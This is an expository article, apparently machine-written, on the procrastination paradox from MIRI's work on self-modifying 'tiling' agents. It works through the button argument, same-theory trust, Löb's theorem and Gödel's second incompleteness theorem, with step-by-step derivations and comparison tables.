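# The procrastination paradox: why an agent that trusts successors using its own theory never presses the button

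## Agents that act only on proofs

The procrastination paradox is an argument about an idealised computer agent that takes an action only when it has a formal proof that the action serves its goal. Suppose the agent's only goal is that somebody press a certain button at some time, and that it trusts every later agent that reasons from the same axioms. It can then prove that a later agent will press the button, so it waits. Every later agent does the same, and nobody ever presses the button.

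The argument grew out of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, on programs that rewrite their own code or build successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the first work, then refined it at two workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano and another in April 2013. Yudkowsky announced the resulting draft that year in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. ("Tiling" agents approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so the pattern repeats.) In July MIRI (2013) announced a December workshop on the main difficulty the draft had run into. Participants wrote up their results during that week and the days after it, in "quick and somewhat dirty form", as Benja Fallenstein put it in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*.

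MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox" among seven short reports. In it, Yudkowsky connects the button story to a theorem about infinite sequences of theories and credits Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, a 2014 conference paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, gives the full button argument alongside a worked-out design for a proof-based agent.

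### The design

An agent of this kind has a fallback policy, which is a fixed rule that names a default action for whatever the agent observes. "Do nothing" would serve. It also has a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts, whose job is to find something better than the default. The suggester has to hand over an action *a* together with a formal proof that, given the observation *o*, the expected utility of *a* is at least that of the default:

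EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, default).

If a checker finds that every step of the proof is valid, the agent takes *a*. If the proof has a flaw, or the suggester returns nothing, the agent takes the default. The agent never has to calculate EU, which only needs to be defined precisely enough to appear in a proof. As long as everything the checker accepts is true, the agent does at least as well as its default, however unreliable the suggester is. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself, works in nearly the same way.

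Engineers mostly rely on tests, but in the *Tiling Agents* announcement Yudkowsky argues for proofs because errors accumulate over repeated rewrites. If a test lets through one catastrophic rewrite in a thousand, independently each time, the chance that at least one gets through over a thousand rewrites is about 63 percent. A proof doesn't add a separate risk at each step, because everything that follows from true axioms is true. The only risk is that the axioms are false. Yudkowsky limits this argument to certain kinds of self-modification inside a computer chip, where events are close to deterministic.

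Nobody presents the design as a picture of a working AI. Yudkowsky compares it to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a chess program, but a person who cannot give even that is confused about chess. One commenter on the announcement objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, in which case work on any single one would almost certainly come to nothing. Yudkowsky replied that a definite formalism at least lets people state which properties it lacks. The procrastination paradox is a fair example, since it reveals a flaw in a natural version of the design.

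### How arithmetic describes proofs and programs

A formal theory T is a fixed set of axioms with rules of proof. A program can check whether a string of symbols is a proof in T, and it can list T's theorems by checking every string in order. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. ZFC, the standard set theory, is much stronger, and mathematicians can formalise most of mathematics in it.

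PA's vocabulary covers only numbers, but it can express facts about proofs through a coding that the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out. Every string of symbols gets a code number. A proof is a finite string, so it has a code number, and a program can decide whether the number *n* codes a proof in T of the sentence with code number *m*. For any relation between two numbers that a program can decide, there is an arithmetical formula that T proves for each pair that stands in the relation and refutes for each pair that does not. Putting "there is an *n* such that" in front of the formula for proofs of φ gives an arithmetical sentence meaning that T proves φ, usually abbreviated □φ. A subscript names some other theory, so □<sub>PA</sub>φ means that PA proves φ.

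The same coding works for programs. A run of a program is a finite list of machine states, so it also has a code number, and "this program outputs 1 within *s* steps" becomes a statement about numbers. P(t) stands for "the agent at time t presses", and G(t) for "some agent at time t or later presses". Under this coding, both are sentences of arithmetic, which T may or may not prove.

The formula □φ contains φ's code number rather than φ itself. Whenever T proves φ, T also proves □φ, because checking a particular proof is a calculation that T can reproduce. But T does not in general prove that □φ implies φ.

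### Consistent but false

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may be unsound. One example, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets as an exercise, is PA plus the axiom □<sub>PA</sub>(0 = 1), which states that PA is inconsistent.

If the enlarged theory produced a contradiction, PA alone would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). So if PA is consistent, as practically every mathematician believes, the enlarged theory is consistent too, even though its extra axiom is false.

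An agent that used this theory could fail even if all its inferences were valid. A program that goes through PA's theorems and stops only if it finds a contradiction will run forever, but the enlarged theory proves that it stops. If the agent would gain something by waiting for the program to finish, it could prove that waiting is worthwhile, its checker would accept the proof, and it would wait forever.

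For each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, the theory proves that this number does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1. It also proves that some number does. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. To see how it avoids outright contradiction, we can look at its models, which are structures in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of PA is the ordinary natural numbers. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number.

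*Integers can be infinite*, a set of lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin, gives an argument for the consistency of infinitely large numbers. It adds to PA a new name *a* and the endless list of axioms *a* > 0, *a* > 1, *a* > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of these axioms, none beyond *a* > *k* for some ordinary number *k*. The number *k* + 1 satisfies all of those, so the contradiction would already arise in PA. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent if PA is. By Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from the incompleteness theorems), every consistent theory of this sort has a model, and in a model of the enlarged theory *a* names an element larger than every ordinary number.

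PA plus "PA is inconsistent" has models for the same reason, but only nonstandard ones, as a contributor to the online discussion *Nonstandard Arithmetic* (2020) observes. In each of them, the number that "codes a proof of 0 = 1" is infinitely large and corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. Time steps are also numbers, so a theory with only nonstandard models can prove that an event happens "at some time" even though, in every model, that time comes after all the ordinary ones. Somebody waiting by a button would never see such an event happen.

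### Three forms of statement

Whether a consistent theory can prove a false statement depends on the statement's logical form. Logicians classify arithmetical statements by the quantifiers in front of a part that a program can check.

A Π1 statement has the form "for all *n*, P(*n*)", where a program can check P(*n*) for each *n*. If the statement is false, some specific number is a counterexample. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses the goal "do not destroy the world" as an example: at every time *t*, the world has not come to an end before *t*. This assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the world, so that a program can check each *t*.

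A Σ1 statement says that there is a number *n* with some property that a program can check. G(t) is Σ1 if each agent must decide within a set time, because a program can then check whether the agent pressed the button. □φ is also Σ1, since it says that a proof of φ exists. A long enough search will confirm any true Σ1 statement, but searching alone can't show that a false one is false. However long the button has gone unpressed, a later agent might still press it.

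A Σ2 statement has the form "there is an *n* such that for all *m*". An example is "from some time on, the lamp stays lit". Watching the lamp for any finite time can't prove or refute this, because a lit lamp may later go out and a dark one may later come on for good.

A consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentences. If it proved "for all *n*, F(*n*)" and F failed for the number 17, PA could verify the failure by calculation, and the theory would contradict itself. Fallenstein relies on this fact in the 2013 note. But a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence. If PA is consistent, so is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which falsely proves that some number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. The theory can refute this for each particular number, but no such refutation contradicts the claim that some number works. An agent whose theory is consistent but unsound can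 therefore prove that someone will press the button when no one will, even though it is right whenever it proves that the world will never end.

### Trusting a successor

In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, an action includes the internal state in which the agent leaves itself. Rewriting its own code is therefore an action, just as moving a robot arm is, and so is leaving the code unchanged. The successor is the agent that acts at the next time step, whether it is a copy, a rewrite or the same program still running. Even an agent that never changes its own code must prove something about its successor to prove anything about the longer run.

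The parent cannot expect to work out its successor's choices one by one. The successor will respond to observations that nobody has made yet, and it may be the better reasoner, which is often the point of building it. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, which gave them good reason to think it was trying to win. The formal setting therefore requires the parent to mention its successor's actions only in general statements that begin "for every action *a*".

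One such statement follows directly from the successor's code, because its checker blocks any action that lacks a proof. If the successor uses the same theory T, the parent can try to reason as follows.

1. For every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then either *a* is the successor's default or □(*a* serves the goal).
2. For every action *a*, if □(*a* serves the goal), then *a* serves the goal.
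3. So every action the successor takes either is its default or serves the goal.

The parent gets line 1 by inspecting the code, and it can check the default separately. It needs line 3 to approve the successor. Line 2 lets the parent infer that a statement is true from the existence of a proof. This line is an instance of same-theory trust, the assumption that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ.

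The assumption looks harmless. The first agent's designers relied on it themselves. They expected the agent to do no worse than its default only because they believed that T's theorems are true. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify its successor with the same argument its designers used to justify the agent. Withholding trust seems almost perverse, since the parent would act on a proof that its own suggester found but refuse to rely on the same proof because another program will find it.

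However, Löb's theorem (1955) implies that a consistent theory cannot prove line 2 in general. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. By this reasoning, an agent that works in PA or ZFC cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. One could still add axioms that make an agent trust successors using its own theory, and the button example shows what the agent would then do.

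## The argument step by step

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. At each time step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. Doing nothing leaves its source code unchanged and puts it in exactly the same situation one step later.

Suppose the agent does nothing now. At the next step it will either press the button or do nothing again. It only does nothing when it has found an argument that somebody will press the button later. So if it does nothing at the next step, it will have found such an argument, and because it trusts its own later reasoning, it concludes that the argument will be correct. The agent therefore expects somebody to press the button either way, and since there is no penalty for waiting, it does nothing now.

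One step later the agent has the same code and faces the same situation, so it reasons the same way and waits again. This repeats at every step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares named the paradox after people who always plan to do a piece of work "later". A person might eventually notice that the work has been sitting there for years. The agent's argument refers only to the next step and the steps after it, so evidence of past waiting doesn't weaken it, even after a million steps.

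The agent would press the button at once if it had no argument that somebody would press it later, since it has no preference for waiting.

### The rule in symbols

The time-indexed version that follows is a reconstruction worked out here. It treats the agent at each time step as a separate agent, so agent 1 is the successor of agent 0, and all of them reason in the same theory T. Agent t defers exactly when T proves that some later agent presses. In symbols:

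P(t) holds exactly when □G(t+1) fails.

G(t) says that some agent at time t or later presses, so it also satisfies

G(t) holds exactly when P(t) or G(t+1) holds.

These definitions are valid, though they may look circular because whether agent t presses depends on the provability of a sentence about agents whose own choices depend on provability. □G(t+1) contains only the code number of G(t+1), and the diagonal lemma, a standard result, guarantees that a formula can refer to its own code number in this way. A programmer can get the same effect by writing a program that prints its own source code.

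The diagonal lemma also lets us write down a theory with same-theory trust. The theory consists of ZFC plus, for every formula φ, the axiom "if this theory proves φ, then φ", where "this theory" means ZFC together with all the added axioms. Such a theory exists as a definite list of axioms, as Fallenstein and Soares note, but its existence does not settle whether anyone should believe the axioms.

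The rule assumes an unlimited proof search. Before pressing, agent t must establish that T has no proof of G(t+1). T has infinitely many proofs, so no program can establish this just by searching them. The rule therefore describes an idealised agent rather than a program someone could run.

The idealisation also changes the logical form of the goal. P(t) is now the statement that no number codes a proof of G(t+1). This statement is Π1, so G(t) is Σ2 rather than Σ1. The derivation works in both cases because same-theory trust applies to statements of every form.

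### Proving that a later agent presses

Agent t needs a proof of G(t+1) before it may defer. Each line of the proof below is carried out inside T, and an arrow means "implies".

1. P(t+1) or □G(t+2). Agent t+1 presses unless T proves G(t+2). The premise is knowledge of the successor's code.
2. P(t+1) → G(t+1). If agent t+1 presses, then some agent at time t+1 or later presses. This follows from the definition of G.
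3. □G(t+2) → G(t+2). The premise is same-theory trust.
4. G(t+2) → G(t+1). An agent at time t+2 or later is also an agent at time t+1 or later. This again follows from the definition of G.
5. □G(t+2) → G(t+1). Lines 3 and 4 give this together.
6. G(t+1). Line 1 offers two cases, and lines 2 and 5 show that G(t+1) holds in both. The premise is reasoning by cases.

The proof covers both the case where agent t+1 presses the button and the case where it doesn't, so it doesn't require predicting which will happen. The conclusion also holds whether or not agent t presses, so agent t can treat its own press as unnecessary.

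The proof of G(t+1) also doesn't contain a proof of G(t+2). It only includes reasoning about what would follow if one existed. Agent 0 has a complete argument of six lines, not an endless chain of proofs that each rely on the next. T's rules of proof would reject such a chain, since a proof has to be finite. The endless chain appears only when we ask which agent is going to press the button.

For the first three agents, the lines are as follows.

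| Line | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Successor's code | P(1) or □G(2) | P(2) or □G(3) | P(3) or □G(4) |
| 2. Definition of G | P(1) → G(1) | P(2) → G(2) | P(3) → G(3) |
| 3. Trust | □G(2) → G(2) | □G(3) → G(3) | □G(4) → G(4) |
| 4. Definition of G | G(2) → G(1) | G(3) → G(2) | G(4) → G(3) |
| 5. From lines 3 and 4 | □G(2) → G(1) | □G(3) → G(2) | □G(4) → G(3) |
| 6. Cases | G(1) | G(2) | G(3) |
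| Decision | Defers | Defers | Defers |

Agent 0 defers because T proves G(1). Agent 1 defers because T proves G(2), and agent 2 defers because T proves G(3). The same six lines work for every t, so no agent ever presses the button. But G(1) is the claim that some agent presses it at time 1 or later, so G(1) is false. G(2), G(3) and all the rest are false for the same reason, so T has proved infinitely many false statements.

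The false premise is line 3, the assumption of trust. Line 1 correctly describes the agents, and lines 2 and 4 hold by definition. For agent 0, line 3 is the claim that if T proves G(2), then G(2) is true. T does prove G(2), but G(2) is false, so trust fails for exactly the sentences the agents rely on.

Since T proves G(1), it also proves □G(1), and so, by the rule, that agent 0 does not press. T proves the same about agent 1, agent 2 and every other particular agent, while still proving that some agent presses. A theory that does this is ω-inconsistent, but Löb's theorem implies that T is also inconsistent outright.

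### If the search has a limit

Real programs have to stop searching at some point. Suppose each agent searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols, defers if it finds one of G(t+1), and otherwise presses. The derivation still holds, because a proof of at most *k* symbols is still a proof and trust applies to it. If *k* is large enough to fit the six-line derivation written out in full, agent 0 will find it and defer.

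With a fixed limit, though, some agent does eventually press. Every proof of G(t+1) has to contain a name for the number t+1, and these names get longer as t grows. Written in binary, the number 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> has more than a million digits. With a limit of a million symbols, an agent at that time step can't find a proof that mentions its successor, so it presses if nobody has pressed before. That could be far too late to be useful. The limit no longer forces a press if it rises fast enough with time, or if the agents use a sentence that doesn't mention the time.

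*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses programs with limited searches that play games against each other. One of them, DupocBot(*k*), cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most *k* that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, both copies find such a proof for every large enough *k*, so both cooperate. Finding the proof therefore helps to make its conclusion true. With the button, by contrast, each proof that somebody will press it causes one more agent not to.

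### Why the agent needs trust

Agent 0 needs line 3 even though it knows how agent 1 reasons and knows that agent 1 defers only with a valid proof. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows why this knowledge is not enough without trust. He imagines a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude only that A is provable. To conclude A, it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

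Agent 0 doesn't even have that option, because it must decide before agent 1 has done anything. With no report or proof available yet, it has only the general statement that if agent 1 defers, a proof exists.

Changing the instructions of Weaver's machine so that it may act on □A as well as on A solves the case of the assistant, but not every case. Weaver describes another, in a form that Cameron Freer suggested to him, where the machine proves only "A or □A". A person would conclude that A holds either way, since whatever is provable is true. The machine can't draw this conclusion, and it may be unable to prove A or □A separately, so neither of its instructions applies.

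The button argument without trust ends up in just this position. Line 1 gives "P(t+1) or □G(t+2)", and P(t+1) implies G(t+1). T also proves that G(t+2) implies G(t+1), so it can turn any proof of G(t+2) into a proof of G(t+1), and it can prove that this is possible. Putting these together, T proves

G(t+1) or □G(t+1).

This is Weaver's sentence, with G(t+1) in place of A. Because the agent trusts successors that use its own theory, it can infer G(t+1) from □G(t+1), so it defers pressing the button. An agent that works in ZFC can't make this inference, so it presses.

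### The 2014 version

In their paper Fallenstein and Soares formalise the argument with expected utilities, using their design with a suggester and a checker. They first work out in general when such an agent can approve an action *a* that leaves behind a successor. The successor has a policy π′, a rule that assigns an action π′(*o*′) to each observation *o*′ it might make. The expected utility of *a* is then

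EU(*o*, *a*) = P′(∗) · EU′<sub>∗</sub> + Σ P′(*o*′) · EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)),

where the sum runs over all possible next observations. P′(*o*′) is the probability that the successor observes *o*′, and EU′ gives the expected utility of what it does in response. The star stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which the successor no longer takes in an observation and carries out an action in the normal way. EU′<sub>∗</sub> is the expected utility in that event.

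To approve *a*, the agent needs T to prove three things. Two concern the environment: the equation above, and the claim that a successor that always used its fallback policy would do at least as well as the present agent's fallback. The third, which requires trust in the successor, is that whatever the successor actually does is at least as good as its fallback.

The button case is about as simple as this model gets. There is one possible observation, so we can leave it out of the notation. There are two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, and the fallback is 1. Pressing is worth 1. Not pressing is worth whatever the next copy of the agent obtains:

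EU(1) = 1 and EU(0) = EU(π),

where π is the action that the next copy takes. The boundary never breaks down, so the starred term vanishes. The equation for expected utility holds by definition, and the comparison of fallbacks reduces to 1 ≥ 1. The suggester has only to prove that EU(0) ≥ EU(1), or in words, that not pressing is at least as good as pressing.

The paper's assumption (4) is same-theory trust: for every formula φ(*n*) about a number *n*, T proves "for all *n*, if □φ(*n*), then φ(*n*)". Actions are coded as numbers, so φ(*a*) can be "EU(*a*) ≥ 1". The suggester can then construct the following proof, which applies the paper's general argument to the button.

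1. Either π = 1, or π = 0 and □(EU(0) ≥ 1). The next copy presses unless its checker has accepted a proof that not pressing is at least as good. This comes from the code.
2. If π = 1, then EU(π) = 1, because pressing is worth 1.
3. □(EU(0) ≥ 1) → EU(0) ≥ 1. This is assumption (4), applied to action 0.
4. If π = 0, then EU(π) ≥ 1, by lines 1 and 3.
5. EU(π) ≥ 1, by cases.
6. EU(0) ≥ EU(1), because EU(0) = EU(π) and EU(1) = 1.

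The suggester hands over action 0 together with these six lines. The checker finds every step valid in T, so the agent doesn't press.

This proof contains no time step. Every copy of the agent has to prove the same sentence, so the sentence never grows too long for a limited search. The suggester is also deterministic, so it always returns the same output for the same observation, and here there is only one observation. If it returns action 0 once, it does so at every step, and the agent never presses the button. If it returns an error at the first step, the agent falls back on pressing immediately.

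None of the six lines depends on which suggester the agent has. If the suggester always returns an error, every copy presses, so EU(0) is 1 and line 6 is true. The agent could have skipped one turn without loss because the next copy would have pressed. If the suggester instead offers the proof, the proof has the same form and the checker still accepts it, but no copy presses. The equation for action 0 then reduces to EU(0) = EU(0), which leaves the value of endless deferral undetermined. If never pressing is worth less than 1, as is surely intended, line 6 is false.

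### The same reasoning without proofs

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument doesn't depend on how the agent works, as long as the agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives an example without formal proofs. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when the program consults the same oracle. Agent t asks the oracle about G(t+1). If the probability that a later agent presses is below 1, agent t has to press. If the probability is 1, agent t may either press or not.

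Suppose G(t) had a probability below 1 for some t. G(t) is true whenever G(t+1) is, so G(t+1) would also have a probability below 1. Agent t would then have to press, which would make G(t) certain and contradict the assumption. So the oracle has to give every G(t) a probability of 1. But then no agent has to press. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to the claim that some agent will press, while assigning probability 0 to each particular agent pressing.

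The time-indexed agents have to defer whenever T proves that somebody will press later, while the agents with the oracle are free to defer but don't have to. One of them could still press, but the oracle's answers would be just as consistent if none of them did, so they can't guarantee that anybody will.

### The assumptions

The proof-based argument, in its two versions, relies on the following assumptions.

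1. T contains a correct description of the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor presses unless it has a proof that justifies waiting.
2. T allows reasoning by cases. It can use "P(t+1) or □G(t+2)" without settling which half is true.
3. T supplies same-theory trust. The time-indexed version needs it only for the sentences G(2), G(3) and so on, and the 2014 version only for "EU(0) ≥ 1".
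4. All the agents use the same theory. The proofs that agent t trusts are proofs in the theory that agent t itself uses.
5. The goal is indifferent to time. A press a million steps from now counts for as much as a press today.
6. A proof that somebody will press later is enough to justify waiting. The agent doesn't have to show that waiting is better than pressing, or say which later agent will press.
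7. Every agent has a successor, so there is always somebody to whom it can leave the pressing.
8. Waiting changes nothing else. The button keeps working, nobody switches the agent off, and the successor has the same choice.
9. The agent actually finds the proof, either because its search goes far enough or because its suggester supplies it.

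## How the argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem

The button argument goes wrong at a single premise, the trust that takes agent t from □G(t+2) to G(t+2). Löb's theorem settles how much trust of this kind a consistent theory can have. For any theory T that contains PA, and any sentence φ:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ anyway. The implication is then trivial, since a theorem follows from any statement.

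Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. H might be true and provable, or false and unprovable, and neither looks contradictory. Löb showed in 1955 that H is provable, because T proves □H → H.

### The proof

The proof relies on three facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out.

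- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Given a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, one can write them one after the other and add χ as a last line.
- **Inner necessitation:** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation carried out inside T, and a full proof for PA takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of T.

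1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Necessitation, applied to one half of line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Distribution.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Distribution again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ. Inner necessitation.
6. □ψ → □φ. Lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ. This is the theorem's assumption.
8. □ψ → φ. Lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ. By line 1, ψ is equivalent to line 8.
10. □ψ. Necessitation, applied to line 9.
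11. φ. Lines 8 and 10.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares this with Curry's paradox, which can "prove" anything, for instance that Santa Claus is real. Let S be the sentence "Santa Claus is real if S is true". If S is true, then both the implication and its condition hold, so Santa Claus is real. This shows that Santa Claus is real if S is true, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus is real. This argument fails in arithmetic because no formula of arithmetic can express "is true". A formula can express "is provable", but T cannot in general pass from "provable" to "true". Line 7 allows that step for φ, the only sentence for which the argument needs it.

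### Gödel's second theorem and the cost of trust

Let φ be "0 = 1". The assumption of Löb's theorem is then that T proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, this implication is equivalent in T to "not □(0 = 1)", the statement that T is consistent (Con). So by Löb's theorem, if T proves Con, then T proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Same-theory trust covers every sentence, including 0 = 1, so any theory that supplies it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares make this substitution in their assumption (4). Their theory, ZFC plus axioms of trust in itself, therefore proves every sentence. An agent using it loses the guarantee that made the design attractive, because for any action, the suggester can supply a valid proof that the action is at least as good as the default.

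By Löb's theorem, T already proves every sentence it trusts, so leaving out 0 = 1 and trusting only the sentences the agent needs is much less promising than it sounds. Fallenstein and Soares apply this to the comparison between a successor's actions and its fallback. If T trusts that comparison for all observations and actions, T must already prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, including actions the successor would never take. The fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies.

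Enriching the theory doesn't help either. Weaver considers giving his proof-checking machine a truth predicate. If the predicate applies only to the original system, it doesn't cover proofs that use the predicate, so the machine may still prove that A is provable without being able to infer A from this. If the predicate applies to itself without restriction, the system is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, no consistent extension of the system allows this inference for every A.

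The same problem arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reads the box as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes", and derives Löb's theorem from the same three facts together with self-referring sentences. This makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent, including S4, S5 and KD45. S4 and S5 contain the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, which is the counterpart of same-theory trust. KD45, a common logic of belief, assumes only that the agent's beliefs do not contradict each other, but it is still inconsistent because this assumption corresponds to same-theory trust applied to the single sentence 0 = 1.

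### The two proofs side by side

The button argument has a counterpart for each of the main ingredients of Löb's proof.

| | Löb's theorem | Button argument |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | P(t) ↔ not □G(t+1), where G(t+1) concerns agents with the same rule |
| Trust | □φ → φ | □G(t+2) → G(t+2) |
| A proof exists | □ψ → □□ψ | If agent t+1 defers, then □G(t+2) |
| Conclusion | φ | G(t+1) |

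The self-reference is more direct in Löb's proof, where ψ refers to itself. Each agent's rule refers only to later agents, so the references continue forever without returning to an earlier agent. In the 2014 version without time steps, the reference is circular, because every copy of the agent looks for a proof of the same sentence. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) conjecture that Löb's theorem also has a proof that refers to itself. It would begin "this proof is a proof of φ", infer □φ, and get φ from the assumption □φ → φ. They leave open whether anyone can make this rigorous.

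Both proofs use trust to get from the existence of a proof to the truth of what it proves. The row about existing proofs is the loosest match. In Löb's proof, we assume within T that ψ is provable and derive, by inner necessitation, that this fact is provable too. Agent t instead sees from its successor's code that agent t+1 defers only if a proof exists. Both steps establish that a proof exists without producing one.

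Löb's proof covers only the case where ψ is provable, so it needs lines 9 to 11 to prove ψ. The button argument also covers the case where there is no proof of G(t+2). In that case, agent t+1 presses the button, which makes G(t+1) true. Since G(t+1) holds in both cases, the argument needs neither ψ nor Löb's theorem.

If all the later agents were replaced with rocks, the button argument would fail, because rocks never press buttons, whatever T proves, and so line 1 would be false. Löb's theorem would still apply, because it doesn't depend on what the successors are. If T has same-theory trust, that trust covers the sentence "some rock presses the button", so T proves that some rock presses the button. Most people would be suspicious of that proof, but the proof about the agents starts from a correct description of their code and looks like ordinary planning.

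The arguments also differ in the effect of proving their conclusions. In Löb's theorem, φ can be any sentence, and proving it usually has no effect on whether it is true. In the paradox, agent t doesn't press the button if it has a proof of G(t+1). This would do no harm if a later agent pressed, but every later agent has a corresponding proof about its own successors, so none of them presses.

### A contradiction from the button alone

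The button argument can be extended to show that T is inconsistent without using Löb's or Gödel's theorems. The derivation starts from the agents' rule and uses the form of trust that Fallenstein and Soares assume, which is that for every number n, if □G(n), then G(n). The six-line derivation of G(t+1) doesn't depend on the value of t, so T can carry it out for all t at once.

1. For every t, G(t+1). This is the six-line derivation with t left as a variable.
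2. □(for every t, G(t+1)). Necessitation.
3. For every t, □G(t+1). A proof of a general statement yields a proof of each instance, and T can verify this.
4. For every t, agent t defers. This is the agents' rule.
5. Not G(1). By line 4, no agent presses at time 1 or later.
6. G(1). This is line 1 with t = 0.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. If T had trust only for the individual sentences G(2), G(3) and so on, these steps would show only that T is ω-inconsistent, because a single proof in T could no longer cover all the agents.

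No step here uses inner necessitation, the fact with the dozen-page proof. It is easier to see why with a single agent. Suppose the agent presses unless T proves that it will press, and let γ be the sentence "the agent presses". Then γ is equivalent to "not □γ", which makes it Gödel's original sentence. By the trust assumption, □γ implies γ, and γ implies that □γ is false. So □γ is false, and the agent presses. But this reasoning is a proof of γ in T, so T also proves □γ, which contradicts its proof that □γ is false. With a line of agents, the same argument is spread out over time.

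### Without trust, pressing is equivalent to consistency

If T is instead an ordinary theory such as PA or ZFC, without the trust axioms, it proves that G(t) is equivalent to Con for every t. The following derivation was also worked out for this report, and each line is again a theorem of T.

1. P(t) → Con. If agent t presses, T does not prove G(t+1). An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T is consistent.
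2. G(t) → Con. If any agent from t onwards presses, line 1 applies to that agent.
3. □G(t+1) → □Con. Line 2 for t+1, with necessitation and distribution.
4. □Con → □(0 = 1). This is Gödel's second theorem, proved inside T.
5. □G(t+1) → □(0 = 1). Lines 3 and 4.
6. Con → P(t). If T is consistent, then by line 5 it does not prove G(t+1), so agent t presses.
7. Con → G(t). Line 6 and the definition of G.

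Line 4 needs a version of Löb's theorem that T itself can prove, namely □(□φ → φ) → □φ. *The Unprovability of Consistency* obtains it by applying Löb's theorem to this sentence, which we can call λ. Suppose both □λ and □(□φ → φ). Inner necessitation gives □□(□φ → φ), and from this and □λ, distribution gives □□φ. Distribution also turns □(□φ → φ) into □□φ → □φ, so □φ follows. T therefore proves □λ → λ, and by Löb's theorem it proves λ. Line 4 is the case where φ is 0 = 1.

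A proof in T that a successor will press would therefore also prove T's consistency. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, so agent 0 finds no proof of G(1) and presses. The Löbian obstacle, which keeps the agent from approving a copy of itself, thus also keeps it from leaving the button to that copy. Fallenstein and Soares accordingly describe the obstacle as the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

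This doesn't show good judgment about waiting, since agent 0 could have skipped a turn and the next agent would have pressed, although T can't prove that it would. By line 6, every agent in the sequence would press if its turn came, because the rule ignores earlier presses.

The equivalence also shows that an agent with this rule cannot safely trust its successors even about the button alone. Suppose the agent trusts only the sentence G(2), so that T proves □G(2) → G(2). Then T proves G(2) by Löb's theorem, and therefore Con by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. The equivalence holds for any T that satisfies the three facts about provability, whatever other axioms T has.

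The result is odder if the agents use PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency and therefore proves that no agent will ever press the button. Because the theory is consistent, it doesn't also prove G(1), so agent 0 follows its rule and presses at once, which makes the theorem that no agent will ever press false.

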